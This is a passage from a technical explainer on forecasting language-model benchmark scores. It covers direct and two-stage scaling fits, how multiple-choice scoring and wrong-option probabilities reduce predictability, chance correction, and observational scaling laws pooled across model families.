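Lourie and colleagues then compared Gadre's results with those of a second project, DataDecide, on ten tasks that both used. They evaluated 200 DataDecide checkpoints, from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean law in DataDecide's. Scores on MMLU improved in both, but the curves differed in shape and noise. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre's results but not in DataDecide's.

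Lourie and colleagues describe such changes of setting as seemingly benign, but some are not small. The projects used different numbers of answer options on CommonsenseQA, which changes the guessing rate and therefore the floor of the curve. They also differed in architecture, prompts and the number of worked examples. Lourie and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the missing BoolQ trend, which is that the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses for it to show. This evidence doesn't prove that a forecast will fail if the setup stays fixed, but it does mean that a forecaster should use exactly the same questions, prompts and scoring rules for the ladder and the large model, and shouldn't borrow a curve from a paper that used different ones.

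### Fitting accuracy to compute

OpenAI made the best-known early forecast of this kind in 2023, for GPT-4. It fitted a power law to smaller models' HumanEval results and extrapolated from about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI noted that scores on individual problems could get worse with scale even though the overall trend was smooth.

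For GPT-4, OpenAI forecast the mean logarithm of the pass rate, which is different from the benchmark score. Suppose a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average pass rate is 45.5%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 9.5%, because the logarithm gives much more weight to the hard problem. If the model never passes one of the problems, the average of the logarithms is undefined, since zero has no logarithm. The forecast therefore needed smaller models that could sometimes solve each problem.

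Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, forecast the score itself. Their formula is

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero, using the average score of ten tiny models as the guessing rate. Taking logarithms again gives log(−log Q) = log A − α log C. If the formula holds, the ladder's scores therefore fall on a straight line when plotted this way.

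As an invented example, let α be 0.2 and let −ln Q be 4 at 10^20 FLOP. Accuracy is then 2% at 10^20 FLOP, 8% at 10^21, 20% at 10^22, 37% at 10^23 and 53% at 10^24. The plot of accuracy against log compute is an S-curve that is steepest at an accuracy of 1/e, or about 37%, whereas an ordinary sigmoid from zero to one is steepest at 50%.

The formula is closely related to the twenty-token arithmetic, where the chance of a correct answer was exp(−20 × loss), so −ln Q was 20 times the loss. If the loss on the answers falls as a power law with no irreducible part, −ln Q also falls as a power law and can be fitted directly, without using the loss. This holds only roughly for a test with questions of mixed difficulty, and Krajewski and colleagues say they have no mechanistic explanation for the formula.

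They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. They fitted the basic formula, which applies to the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP and forecast the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The error averaged 2.0 points over twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of school science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K.

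A version for models with other ratios of tokens to parameters replaces compute with two terms, −log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Its average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, including every run at the highest ratio, 160 tokens per parameter.

Krajewski and colleagues also compared four methods on runs beyond 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The "broken" power law in the table is a more flexible curve that can change slope once. R² measures how closely a method matched the runs used to fit it, where 1 is a perfect match.

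| Method | Average error on larger runs | R² on fitted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law for −log Q | 1.5 points | 0.986 |
| Direct, broken power law | 2.0 points | 0.993 |
| Two-stage, straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 points | 0.943 |
| Two-stage, sigmoid from loss to accuracy | 4.7 points | 0.974 |

Krajewski and colleagues write that the two-stage fits often matched the training data better but still forecast worse, which they attribute to first-stage errors growing in the second stage. On average, the two-stage methods did forecast worse, but they also matched the fitted runs less well than either direct method, not better. They may also have forecast worse because they have more adjustable constants. The sigmoid alone has four, while the direct power law has two in total.

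The result also covers only short extrapolations. Meta's two-stage forecast for Llama 3 went about 3,800 times beyond the largest of its small runs, compared with 6.7 times here. In the twelve-benchmark test, the simple power law beat the broken power law on six benchmarks and lost on the other six, so it is not always the better direct method.

The formula also has no ceiling below 100%, although benchmarks often contain ambiguous or mislabeled questions. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with an adjustable ceiling for such benchmarks. They don't provide calibrated uncertainty ranges for their forecasts.

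Direct fits depend even more on the training data than two-stage fits do. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4 alone, the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics, at compute budgets up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The formula still fitted eight other tasks well, with new constants. A curve fitted to the first set would have badly overestimated the second set's scores on code and mathematics, because the curve's only input is compute.

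Fitting accuracy directly doesn't help when the smaller models all score near chance. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They found that extrapolation became reliable only above an amount of compute that differed between tasks. The Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP all scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, so this rule would have excluded them all. That would have left at most the models at 10^22 FLOP for a forecast at 10^23, and a single compute budget can't determine the formula's two constants.

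Van Adrichem and colleagues kept such models in the fit when they fitted an ordinary sigmoid from compute to GSM8K accuracy on Delphi. The largest model's true score was about 26%. The sigmoid's forecast was 13 points too low when fitted to models of up to 10^20 FLOP, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. With only the three smallest models, the forecast was too high.

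### Choosing between the two

If several models in the ladder score well above the floor and the large model will use the same recipe and data, the direct fit is the better first choice. It needs only compute and scores, has few constants to estimate, and did better in Krajewski's comparison. Scores above the floor at only one or two compute budgets are not enough, because a straight line can pass through any two points even when the fit is bad.

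The two-stage method is more useful when the recipe is changing, because the forecaster can refit the loss curve and keep the accuracy curve, as Chen and colleagues did for models that grew during training. A change in training data is harder to handle because it can alter both curves. The two stages also help locate errors, since the accuracy curve must be wrong if the large model's loss matches the forecast but its score doesn't.

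If every model in the ladder scores at the floor, only the two-stage method can give a forecast, and only if models from outside the ladder have already passed the test. The forecaster should then calculate how much the predicted accuracy changes if bits per byte is off by 1% or 2%, and report that range. If no available model has passed, neither method can predict when the score will rise.

When both methods are possible, the forecaster can backtest them by setting aside the largest ladder models, fitting each method to the rest and comparing the errors. The compute gap between the fitted and held-out models should be as close as possible to the gap in the real forecast, since a method that works over a factor of 7 may not work over a factor of 300. If both methods do about equally well but disagree about the large model, the forecaster should report both predictions. The true uncertainty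 is probably wider than the difference between them, because both fits depend on the same small models.

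## Multiple-choice tests and the probability on wrong options

A forecast based on task loss tracks only the probability of the correct answer. But a model passes a multiple-choice question only if the correct option has a higher probability than every wrong one, so the forecast leaves out information that affects the result. Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed this problem in their 2024 paper on why benchmark scores are hard to predict.

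### From log probability to a score

Scoring starts with the log probability that the model gives to the correct option. At this stage the option competes with everything else the model could have written, not just with the other listed options. Three calculations then turn it into a score:

p(correct) = exp(log probability of the correct option)

q(correct) = p(correct) / (sum of p over all listed options)

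accuracy = 1 if q(correct) is the largest q, and 0 otherwise

The second line renormalises by dropping the probability on text outside the listed options and rescaling the rest to add up to one. The Brier score also uses these renormalised probabilities. It is (1 − q(correct))² plus the square of each wrong option's q, so lower is better.

Suppose a small and a larger model answer the same four-option question.

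| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.35, 0.03, 0.02 |
| Log probability of the correct option | −2.30 | −1.20 |
| Renormalised probability of the correct option | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Brier score | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The correct option's probability tripled, but the larger model failed the question. The total probability on the listed options rose from 0.20 to 0.70, and most of that gain went to one wrong option. Every measure that takes the wrong options into account got worse.

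The model always passes when the correct option's renormalised probability is above 0.5. Below that, the result depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong options. If the correct option has 0.4, the model passes when the other three have 0.2 each and fails when one of them has 0.6.

### How much predictability each step loses

Schaeffer and colleagues scored five model families on twelve benchmarks, using models of at most 13 billion parameters. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the score at each step, then counted the questions with a high correlation. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the correct option. That share fell to about 40% after renormalising and was lower still for accuracy.

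The Brier score did no better than the renormalised probability it is calculated from. This limits the 2023 argument that smoother metrics make progress visible, since a smooth metric can still depend on the probability on the wrong options.

The fall in correlation at the last step is partly an artefact of scoring each question as 0 or 1. If eight models take a question and only the largest passes, the rank correlation with compute is 0.58, even though no smaller model outperforms a larger one. The fall at the renormalising step is better evidence because the score there is still continuous. However, these correlations don't show how well scores can be forecast, and the study did not include a backtest.

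Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and found a related effect when the models could look up documents while answering. On five of six multiple-choice benchmarks, retrieval raised the likelihood of the correct answer more in smaller models, but raised accuracy more in larger ones. The Brier score mostly followed the same pattern as accuracy, so the reversal came from the probability on the wrong options and not from the final pass-or-fail step. The experiment measured the benefit of retrieval, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary compute trend reverses.

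### Why the fluctuations don't average out

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts in probability between wrong options don't cancel out over thousands of questions, because accuracy is not a linear function of the probabilities. For example, a model might give the correct option a probability of 0.30 on each of 100 questions, and the three wrong options an average of 0.12. It passes all 100 if each wrong option gets 0.12, but fails all 100 if one gets 0.34 and the other two get 0.01 each.

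Moving probability from one wrong option to another can turn a pass into a fail or a fail into a pass, but only one of these is possible on any given question. These changes cancel out over the whole test only if both kinds are equally common, which is not guaranteed.

Even so, forecasts for whole benchmarks often work without any information about wrong options. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, forecast MMLU performance accurately using only the loss on correct answers. This can work even if the probabilities on wrong options change, provided they change in much the same way in the large models as they did across the ladder's smaller models.

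On ARC-Challenge, the same method predicted accuracies 10 and 11 points too low for the two large models. Part of that error came from the loss forecast, but even when Bhagia and colleagues used the models' true loss, the predictions were about 8% and 6% too low in relative terms. The probability on wrong options could explain the remaining error, and so could fitting the sigmoid to models too small to show its upper half. Meta's Llama 3 forecast also used stronger models from an earlier family and did well on the same benchmark, which favours the second explanation.

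### Fitting a trend to each wrong option

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every option of every question and calculating the score from the predicted probabilities, but they left the fitting to future work. In their data, the probabilities of correct and wrong options tended to rise together with compute, so such trends may exist. But among questions with the same probability on the correct option, the probability on wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude.

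The worked example shows how a small error in a growth rate can change the forecast from fail to pass. Suppose the smaller model used 10^20 FLOP and the larger one 10^22, and that both probabilities follow power laws in compute. With each tenfold increase in compute, the correct option's probability grows by a factor of 1.73 and that of the leading wrong option by 2.65. The wrong option then takes the lead at about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, so the larger model fails. If the wrong option's growth factor were 2.4 instead, about 10% lower, it would take the lead at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly three times as much compute, and the larger model would pass.

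At 10^24 FLOP, the same power laws give the correct option a probability of 0.90 and the wrong one 2.45, which is impossible. The forecaster would have to fit all the options jointly to keep their probabilities from adding up to more than one. If a wrong option's probability rises at first, it must later fall for the model to master the question, and data from the rise may give no indication of when the fall will begin. MMLU has 14,042 questions with four options each, so the method would need more than 56,000 curves, each fitted to data from perhaps a dozen models.

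Some errors would cancel, though. If a model adapts to the style of the answers and this raises the probability of all four options by the same factor, their ranking doesn't change.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a backtest of separate trends for each wrong option. The closest attempts merge the wrong options or leave them out:

- Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, treat all the wrong options as one and group questions by difficulty, because single questions are too noisy.
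- *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) sets average accuracy equal to g + (1 − g) × p(correct), where g is the guessing rate. For questions like the worked example, this predicts a rise from 32.5% to 47.5% when the true result is a fall.
- *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) borrows a method from educational testing that gives each question its own parameters. It models accuracy and the probability of the correct choice, not the individual wrong options.

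Wu and Lo's approach comes closest to a forecast. They tested 56 models on MMLU and defined a question as hard if the smaller models gave its correct option a low renormalised probability. As compute increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. These changes roughly offset each other, so the average stayed flat until both groups were improving.

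One of the hard questions is where heat doesn't flow from and to, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models below about 3 × 10^22 FLOP gave an average probability of 0.18 to the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy". They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question had no "doesn't". Wu and Lo conclude that small models overlook the negation. That can't fully explain the result, since "cold to hot ever" also got 0.29 and would be wrong without the "doesn't".

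To forecast accuracy, they fitted one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, averaged the two, and converted the result to accuracy with a straight line. On MMLU and two other datasets, this predicted the rise in accuracy better than a sigmoid fitted to accuracy directly. However, they chose the starting point of the rise by eye when they could already see the larger models' results, and they used every model up to that point. A forecaster whose models stop earlier would have less data to fit. The forecast may also be unreliable because the curve for easy questions is a fifth-degree polynomial, which can swing wildly outside the range of the data.

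Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler way to use the wrong options, with a task loss that covers both correct and incorrect answers. This helped on some tasks, but the loss on correct answers alone worked best for MMLU, so it is worth comparing both versions in a backtest.

### Full-text answers or letters

An evaluator can present a multiple-choice question in two ways. In the full-text format, the model sees only the question, and the evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to the text of each option. In the lettered format, the prompt also lists the options, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D.

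Small models need the full-text format. Bhagia and colleagues note that it tracks progress across a wide range of model sizes, while models can't handle the lettered format until they have several billion parameters. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), which describes a competition on evaluating models early in training, gives lettered MMLU as an example of a test with no meaningful signal for small models, whereas a full-text variant gave a clearer curve.

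Scoring by answer letter also removes much of the advantage of tracking likelihood. If the four letters hold nearly all the probability, renormalising changes little, and the correct letter's probability stays near 0.25, as accuracy does, until the model can tell the options apart. This may be one reason why Du and colleagues found that even continuous metrics stayed flat on MMLU.

However, the two formats are different tests, so a forecast of full-text accuracy doesn't predict a published score on the lettered format. To predict that score, the forecaster needs some models large enough to use the letters.

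A score based on answer letters also means little if the model was about to write something else. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) compares two checks for this: whether the listed options together hold more than half of the probability, and whether the most likely next token is one of them. The checks disagreed on only 13 of 1,024 readings, so either is usually enough.

### Subtracting chance

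Rescaling accuracy so that guessing counts as zero assumes that a model knows the answer to a share a of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With k options its accuracy is then

accuracy = a + (1 − a)/k

and solving for a gives the corrected score. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a test of intuition about training neural networks, varied the number of options from 2 to 10 and found that this formula fitted four models well (R² of at least 0.94). The fit also included the trivial case of one option, where every model scores 100%, which makes a good match easier.

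A model can also raise its score by ruling out wrong options. If it rules out two of the three wrong options on every question and guesses between the remaining two, it scores 50%. The formula then estimates that it can answer a third of the questions without guessing, although it guesses on all of them. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) measures this effect by pooling the options of several questions. With five four-option questions, the model has to choose each answer from all 20 options, so it may pick another question's answer over an option that was only the least implausible of its original four. The paper calls the resulting drop in accuracy the "elimination credit".

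Pooling also lowers the guessing rate from 25% to 5%. On 1,000 questions, this halves the random scatter in the score of a model that guesses, from about 1.4 percentage points to 0.7, so a small improvement is easier to see. Pooling may make the test harder, so the forecaster has to use pooling for every model in the fit.

Scores corrected for guessing can be negative, and forecasters should keep the negative values. Tempting wrong options can push a model below the guessing rate, as happened on Wu and Lo's hard questions. Replacing negative values with zero would hide these below-chance results and make models that are only guessing look slightly better than chance on average.

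### Which likelihood to track

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) compared several likelihood metrics for choosing a large model's training data by testing small models. They trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. For each pair of datasets, they used the small models to predict which would produce the better billion-parameter model, judged by full-text accuracy on ten benchmarks. Random guessing would be right for half of the pairs.

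The table applies their metrics to the worked example. In practice, they averaged each metric over all questions and adjusted the likelihoods for answer length.

| Metric | Definition | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Prob | Probability of the correct option | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Total Prob | Sum over all listed options | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Norm Correct Prob | Correct option after renormalising | 0.50 | 0.43 |
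| Margin | Correct option minus the likeliest wrong one | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Accuracy | 1 if the correct option is likeliest | 1 | 0 |

At most small scales, Correct Prob and Total Prob predicted the better dataset at least as well as any other metric, and they had a clear advantage on five of the ten benchmarks. Accuracy and the two metrics that penalise wrong options tended to predict better than them within a factor of ten of the target's compute. Correct Prob and Total Prob sometimes became less reliable as compute increased.

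Total Prob's success is surprising because it counts probability on a wrong option as much as probability on the right one. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may show whether a model has been exposed to the subject. If so, likelihood in very small models mostly measures familiarity with the field, and the ability to tell right from wrong answers develops later.

On two programming benchmarks, where accuracy was useless at small scale, switching to Correct Prob also raised the share of correct predictions from about chance to 80%. The switch made no difference on two mathematics benchmarks.

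These results are about ranking datasets, which is easier than predicting a score. A metric can rank two datasets correctly without being able to predict whether the large model will score 30% or 60%. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight versions of scaling-law extrapolation, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets with small models of a single size.

The log probability of the correct option is the natural starting point for a long extrapolation from small models. As the ladder approaches the target's compute, the forecaster should give more weight to the renormalised probability, the margin and accuracy. Saving the probability of every option for every question lets the forecaster calculate all of these measures later without rerunning the models.

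### Tests of hazardous knowledge

WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a four-option test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't study WMDP, but they analysed MMLU's college biology and computer security questions separately and reported the same loss of predictability in both.

On such a test, even a falling score can hide progress, as it does in the worked example.

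Relying on the correct option's probability alone has the opposite problem, because it can rise along with the wrong options' probabilities when the model has read more biology of any kind. The evaluator should plot it next to the renormalised probability. If the correct option's probability is rising but the renormalised probability isn't, the model is becoming more familiar with the field but isn't yet better at picking out the right answers. That is a reason to test more often, but weak grounds for predicting when the score will rise.

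A high score can also overstate a model's ability, since the model may have eliminated the wrong options without being able to produce the answer unaided. Testing with pooled options would show how much of the score depends on elimination. An open-ended test is needed to show whether the model can produce the answer without options.

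## Pooling published models from many families

An evaluator who can't afford to train a model ladder can study published models instead. But these models differ in data and design as well as scale, so two models trained with the same compute can have very different abilities. A plot of scores against compute therefore mixes the effect of scale with the effects of data and design.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto combine each model's scores on standard benchmarks into a few measures of general capability, then relate those measures to performance on the task of interest. They call the resulting trend an *observational scaling law*.

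### The method

Ruan and colleagues collected scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, for 77 base models from 21 families. A base model has had only the initial training on text. With chat models and later releases, the total was more than 100 models.

Principal component analysis summarised the scores as the weighted sums that best preserve the differences between models. The first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second component weighted towards reasoning and a third weighted towards programming brought the total to about 97%.

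The forecast then uses two equations:

S = θ_f · log C + ν_f

accuracy = (1 − h) + h · σ(β · S + α)

S is the list of a model's three component scores, C is its training compute and σ is the standard sigmoid. The floor, 1 − h, was zero in most fits. The subscript f marks constants that differ between families, because one family may gain more capability than another from the same compute. The other constants are the same for every family. Pooling is justified by the resulting assumption that two models with equal capability should do equally well on the task, whoever trained them.

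Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with log compute (R² above 0.9). The other two components followed compute less closely.

The last step converts capability into units of compute. Within a single reference family, β · S + α is itself a straight line in log compute, w · log C + b. Solving for compute gives the amount that the reference family would need to match any given model:

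log C_equivalent = (β · S + α − b) / w

Ruan and colleagues chose Llama 2 as the reference family.

### Three models with similar compute

One of their published formulas predicts GSM8K accuracy with *chain of thought*, which means that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They left GSM8K itself out of the inputs. With the three components written out as benchmark scores between 0 and 1, the formula is

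z = 5.03 MMLU + 2.04 ARC-Challenge − 0.10 HellaSwag + 0.96 Winogrande + 1.75 TruthfulQA − 2.39 XWinograd + 2.58 HumanEval − 4.77

and the predicted accuracy is σ(z). For Llama 2 models, z is about 2.04 · log₁₀ C − 5.53, with C in units of 10^21 FLOP. The table applies both formulas to three models in the dataset.

| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | z | Predicted accuracy | Llama 2 equivalent (FLOP) |
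|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 66 billion parameters | 7.1 × 10^22 | −2.76 | 6% | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.4 × 10^22 | −1.64 | 16% | 8.0 × 10^22 |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion | 5.8 × 10^22 | −0.52 | 37% | 2.9 × 10^23 |

The Qwen model used the least compute of the three but has the highest predicted score. Llama 2 would need about five times Qwen's compute to match it. About two thirds of the gap in z between Qwen and OPT comes from the difference in their MMLU scores, which are 57% and 27%.

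The individual weights are hard to interpret because the benchmarks are strongly correlated, so many different sets of weights would give similar predictions. For example, the negative weight on XWinograd, a multilingual language test, doesn't mean that getting better at it makes a model worse at mathematics.

### Tests on stronger models

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models that used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, and predicted the scores of the other 30. Four of the target tasks came from Wei's list of emergent abilities: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of that, because many models below the original limit already scored near 100%.

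On all four tasks, the components predicted the stronger models' scores with a much lower mean squared error than training compute did. Most models in the fit did badly, but the forecasts depended on some that scored slightly above chance. On the Persian task, where very few models scored above chance, the confidence interval was wider. On a further task, transcribing words into phonetic symbols, the forecast matched the rise in scores only roughly, possibly because none of the input benchmarks tests anything similar.

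Ruan and colleagues chose three components partly because three predicted best across their tasks, so the reported errors are somewhat too low. They also varied the cut-off between weak and strong models on the emergent tasks, and three components predicted better than both compute and model size in 7 of 8 comparisons.

Ruan and colleagues next predicted scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that require a chat model to act over many steps. This time they held out the top tenth of models by score, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The curves predicted these models' scores accurately, even though the models used in the fit were much weaker. The test is limited because so few models were held out, and when the researchers held out a fifth of the AgentBench models, the forecasts were somewhat low. HumanEval had the largest weight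 on both benchmarks, so programming ability seems to matter most for these agent tasks.

The third group of tests asked how much a prompting technique would help stronger models. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores without chain of thought, another with it, and a third for *self-consistency*, which combines the answers from five sampled chains of thought. The formulas give these accuracies for Llama 2 models:

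| Method | At 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP | At 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 17% |
| Chain of thought | 17% | 61% |
| Self-consistency | 18% | 66% |

Chain of thought adds about 10 points to the smaller model's score and 44 to the larger model's, so a safety evaluator who tested only direct answers would underestimate the larger model by much more.

### The forecasts fixed in May 2024

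Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to test them four months later on new models. By September they had 20 new base models to test, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which used about 450 times the compute of the default cut-off. The formulas for the emergent tasks extrapolated accurately to these models. The forecasts for GSM8K were reasonable with chain of thought and "a bit off" for direct answers, though still better than forecasts from compute. The follow-up didn't cover the agent benchmarks.

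This is good evidence for the link between general capability and the target tasks. But each forecast used the new model's own benchmark scores as inputs. For example, Ruan and colleagues fit a curve to weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance, but used GPT-4's own scores to place it on that curve. They clarified this in July 2024. An evaluator can use such a forecast to estimate how a finished model will do on an expensive test before running the test. To forecast the results of a model that hasn't been trained yet, the evaluator must first predict its capability.

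Applying the method to a new test requires evaluating only a small set of models. Ruan and colleagues selected 12 of the 47 models to cover the range of capabilities, and the curves fitted to those 12 were nearly as accurate as curves fitted to all 47. Curves fitted to randomly selected models were much less accurate, even with more models.

### Forecasting models that don't exist yet

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) pooled model families and predicted scores directly from compute. Owen corrected for over-training by replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that would reach the same loss under a standard scaling law. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), this predicted aggregate performance on BIG-Bench but not performance on individual tasks. The correction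 doesn't account for better data or architecture, so much of the difference between families remains.

*Sloth* (Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) keeps the few shared skills but predicts them from parameter count and training tokens, with a separate efficiency for each family. A forecaster can then predict how a large model will perform before it exists, as long as there are smaller models from its family. *Sloth* also uses the predicted skills to forecast performance on coding and emotional intelligence tasks, and the effect of extra computation at answering time.

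Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods for forecasting the best score that any model would reach by a given date. Each method starts from either compute or release date and predicts the score directly, through the first principal component, or through the *Elo rating* from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers. They tested the methods on 38 models, each time fitting to earlier releases and predicting later ones. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for the leading models, in percentage points.

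| Starting point | Direct | Through Elo | Through first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The best two forecasting methods start from release date, probably because it reflects better training methods as well as growing compute. Their drawback is that they assume the whole field will keep improving at the same pace. The test was also short, with some forecast periods lasting only two months.

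For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo rating from date and then benchmark score from Elo, because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating. They covered three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), Cybench (security exercises) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research engineering). The "simple" forecasts assume a basic set of tools around the model, and the "best" ones assume the strongest publicly known set-up.

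| Benchmark | January 2026, simple | January 2026, best | Threshold and central date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (best) | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (best) | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0, the expert baseline, in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

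In November 2025, Anthropic reported a SWE-bench Verified score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, among the highest published by then. That is 27 points above the simple forecast for January 2026 and 6 points below the best one. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for the new models that reason at length before answering.

The benchmark may explain part of that. Epoch AI's page "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026) describes an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that fixed every bug correctly might score only about 84%, below the 100% ceiling of Pimpale's sigmoid.

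Cybench and RE-Bench are harder to grade because a fair comparison needs a similar set-up. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% or 62% depending only on the set-up.

### The best score at a given amount of compute

Safety evaluators often care more about the strongest version of a model than the average one, since anyone with the weights can train it further. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated a *capability boundary*, the 98th percentile score among further-trained models with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 5,000 existing results and their own evaluations of 2,400 models.

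The boundary is a sigmoid function of log compute. The fitting penalty per point of distance is 0.98 for models above the curve and 0.02 for models below it, so only about 2% of models end up above the curve. At 10^24 FLOP, the estimated boundary was 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

To measure drift, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods, ending in March 2025, then fitted the boundary to one period and counted how many models in the next exceeded it. On four of six benchmarks, the share of models below the boundary stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%. Even a 2-point drop, to 96%, would mean that twice as many models as intended had exceeded the boundary. A flat line that ignored compute was off by only 3.6 points on average over all six benchmarks, compared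 with 2.2 for the sigmoid. They also limited the check to amounts of compute present in both periods, so it tests whether the boundary lasts over time, not whether it extends to larger models.

The boundary rose most in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues estimate that for a model with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest level of MATH between the earliest and latest models in their data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this increase comes from extra compute, since newer models of the same size often train on more text. Post-training also raised mathematics scores far above those of the base models, but added little on MMLU-Pro. A compute threshold for a mathematical ability can therefore go out of date quickly, while one for factual knowledge will probably last longer.

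### Where pooling goes wrong

Contamination, or test questions leaking into training data, can make a model look more capable than it is. If the input benchmarks are contaminated, the forecast for the target will be too high. Zhang and colleagues point to a 1-billion-parameter model that scored 48% on the hardest level of MATH, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8%. They didn't investigate the cause. Fitting a high percentile instead of the maximum limits the influence of such outliers, but it doesn't help if many developers train on the same leaked questions.

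They also looked for contamination in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by checking whether models released after the competition scored higher on it than their scores on an older test predicted. The difference across 90 models was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so a modest effect is still possible.

Saturated inputs cause a different error. Once most models score near the top of HellaSwag or Winogrande, those benchmarks can no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. Combining easy and hard benchmarks helps, and Ruan's first component kept rising over about five orders of magnitude of compute, but it will stop rising once every input is saturated. Zhang and colleagues found that an older leaderboard, which included HellaSwag, Winogrande and GSM8K, had saturated while it was still in use. The forecaster can add harder benchmarks, but then has to run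 the older models on them. Elo ratings have no ceiling, but they only measure a model relative to the others in the pool.

Reinforcement learning and long reasoning at answering time can change how benchmark scores relate to success on the target task. Most of the models in Ruan's and Pimpale's fits came before these methods spread. A model trained extensively on mathematics and code may do much better on an agent task than expected from its general knowledge, or its high scores on short problems may overstate how well it handles long ones. Evaluators can check whether new models keep falling on the same side of the fitted curve. If they do, reasoning models need their own fit, with the same limit on reasoning length for the inputs and the target.

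Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute. Observational laws still work for a finished model because they need only its scores, and forecasts of future models can use release dates instead. But a forecast based on release dates can't predict how a particular developer's next run will perform. The developer knows its own compute and can fit the line from compute to capability for its own family, although few families have enough models for a reliable fit. Compute figures can also be incomplete. The Phi models look unusually efficient, but their figures leave out the compute used to generate their synthetic training data.

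A large pool contains fewer independent observations than its size suggests. Llama 3 8B is the base model for 633 of the leaderboard entries that Zhang and colleagues used. Models in one family share data and design, so they tend to fall on the same side of the fitted curve. Ruan's main test fitted smaller models and tested on larger ones from the same families, which is easier than predicting an unfamiliar family. A stricter backtest would leave out one family at a time, and the uncertainty range should come from resampling families instead of single models.

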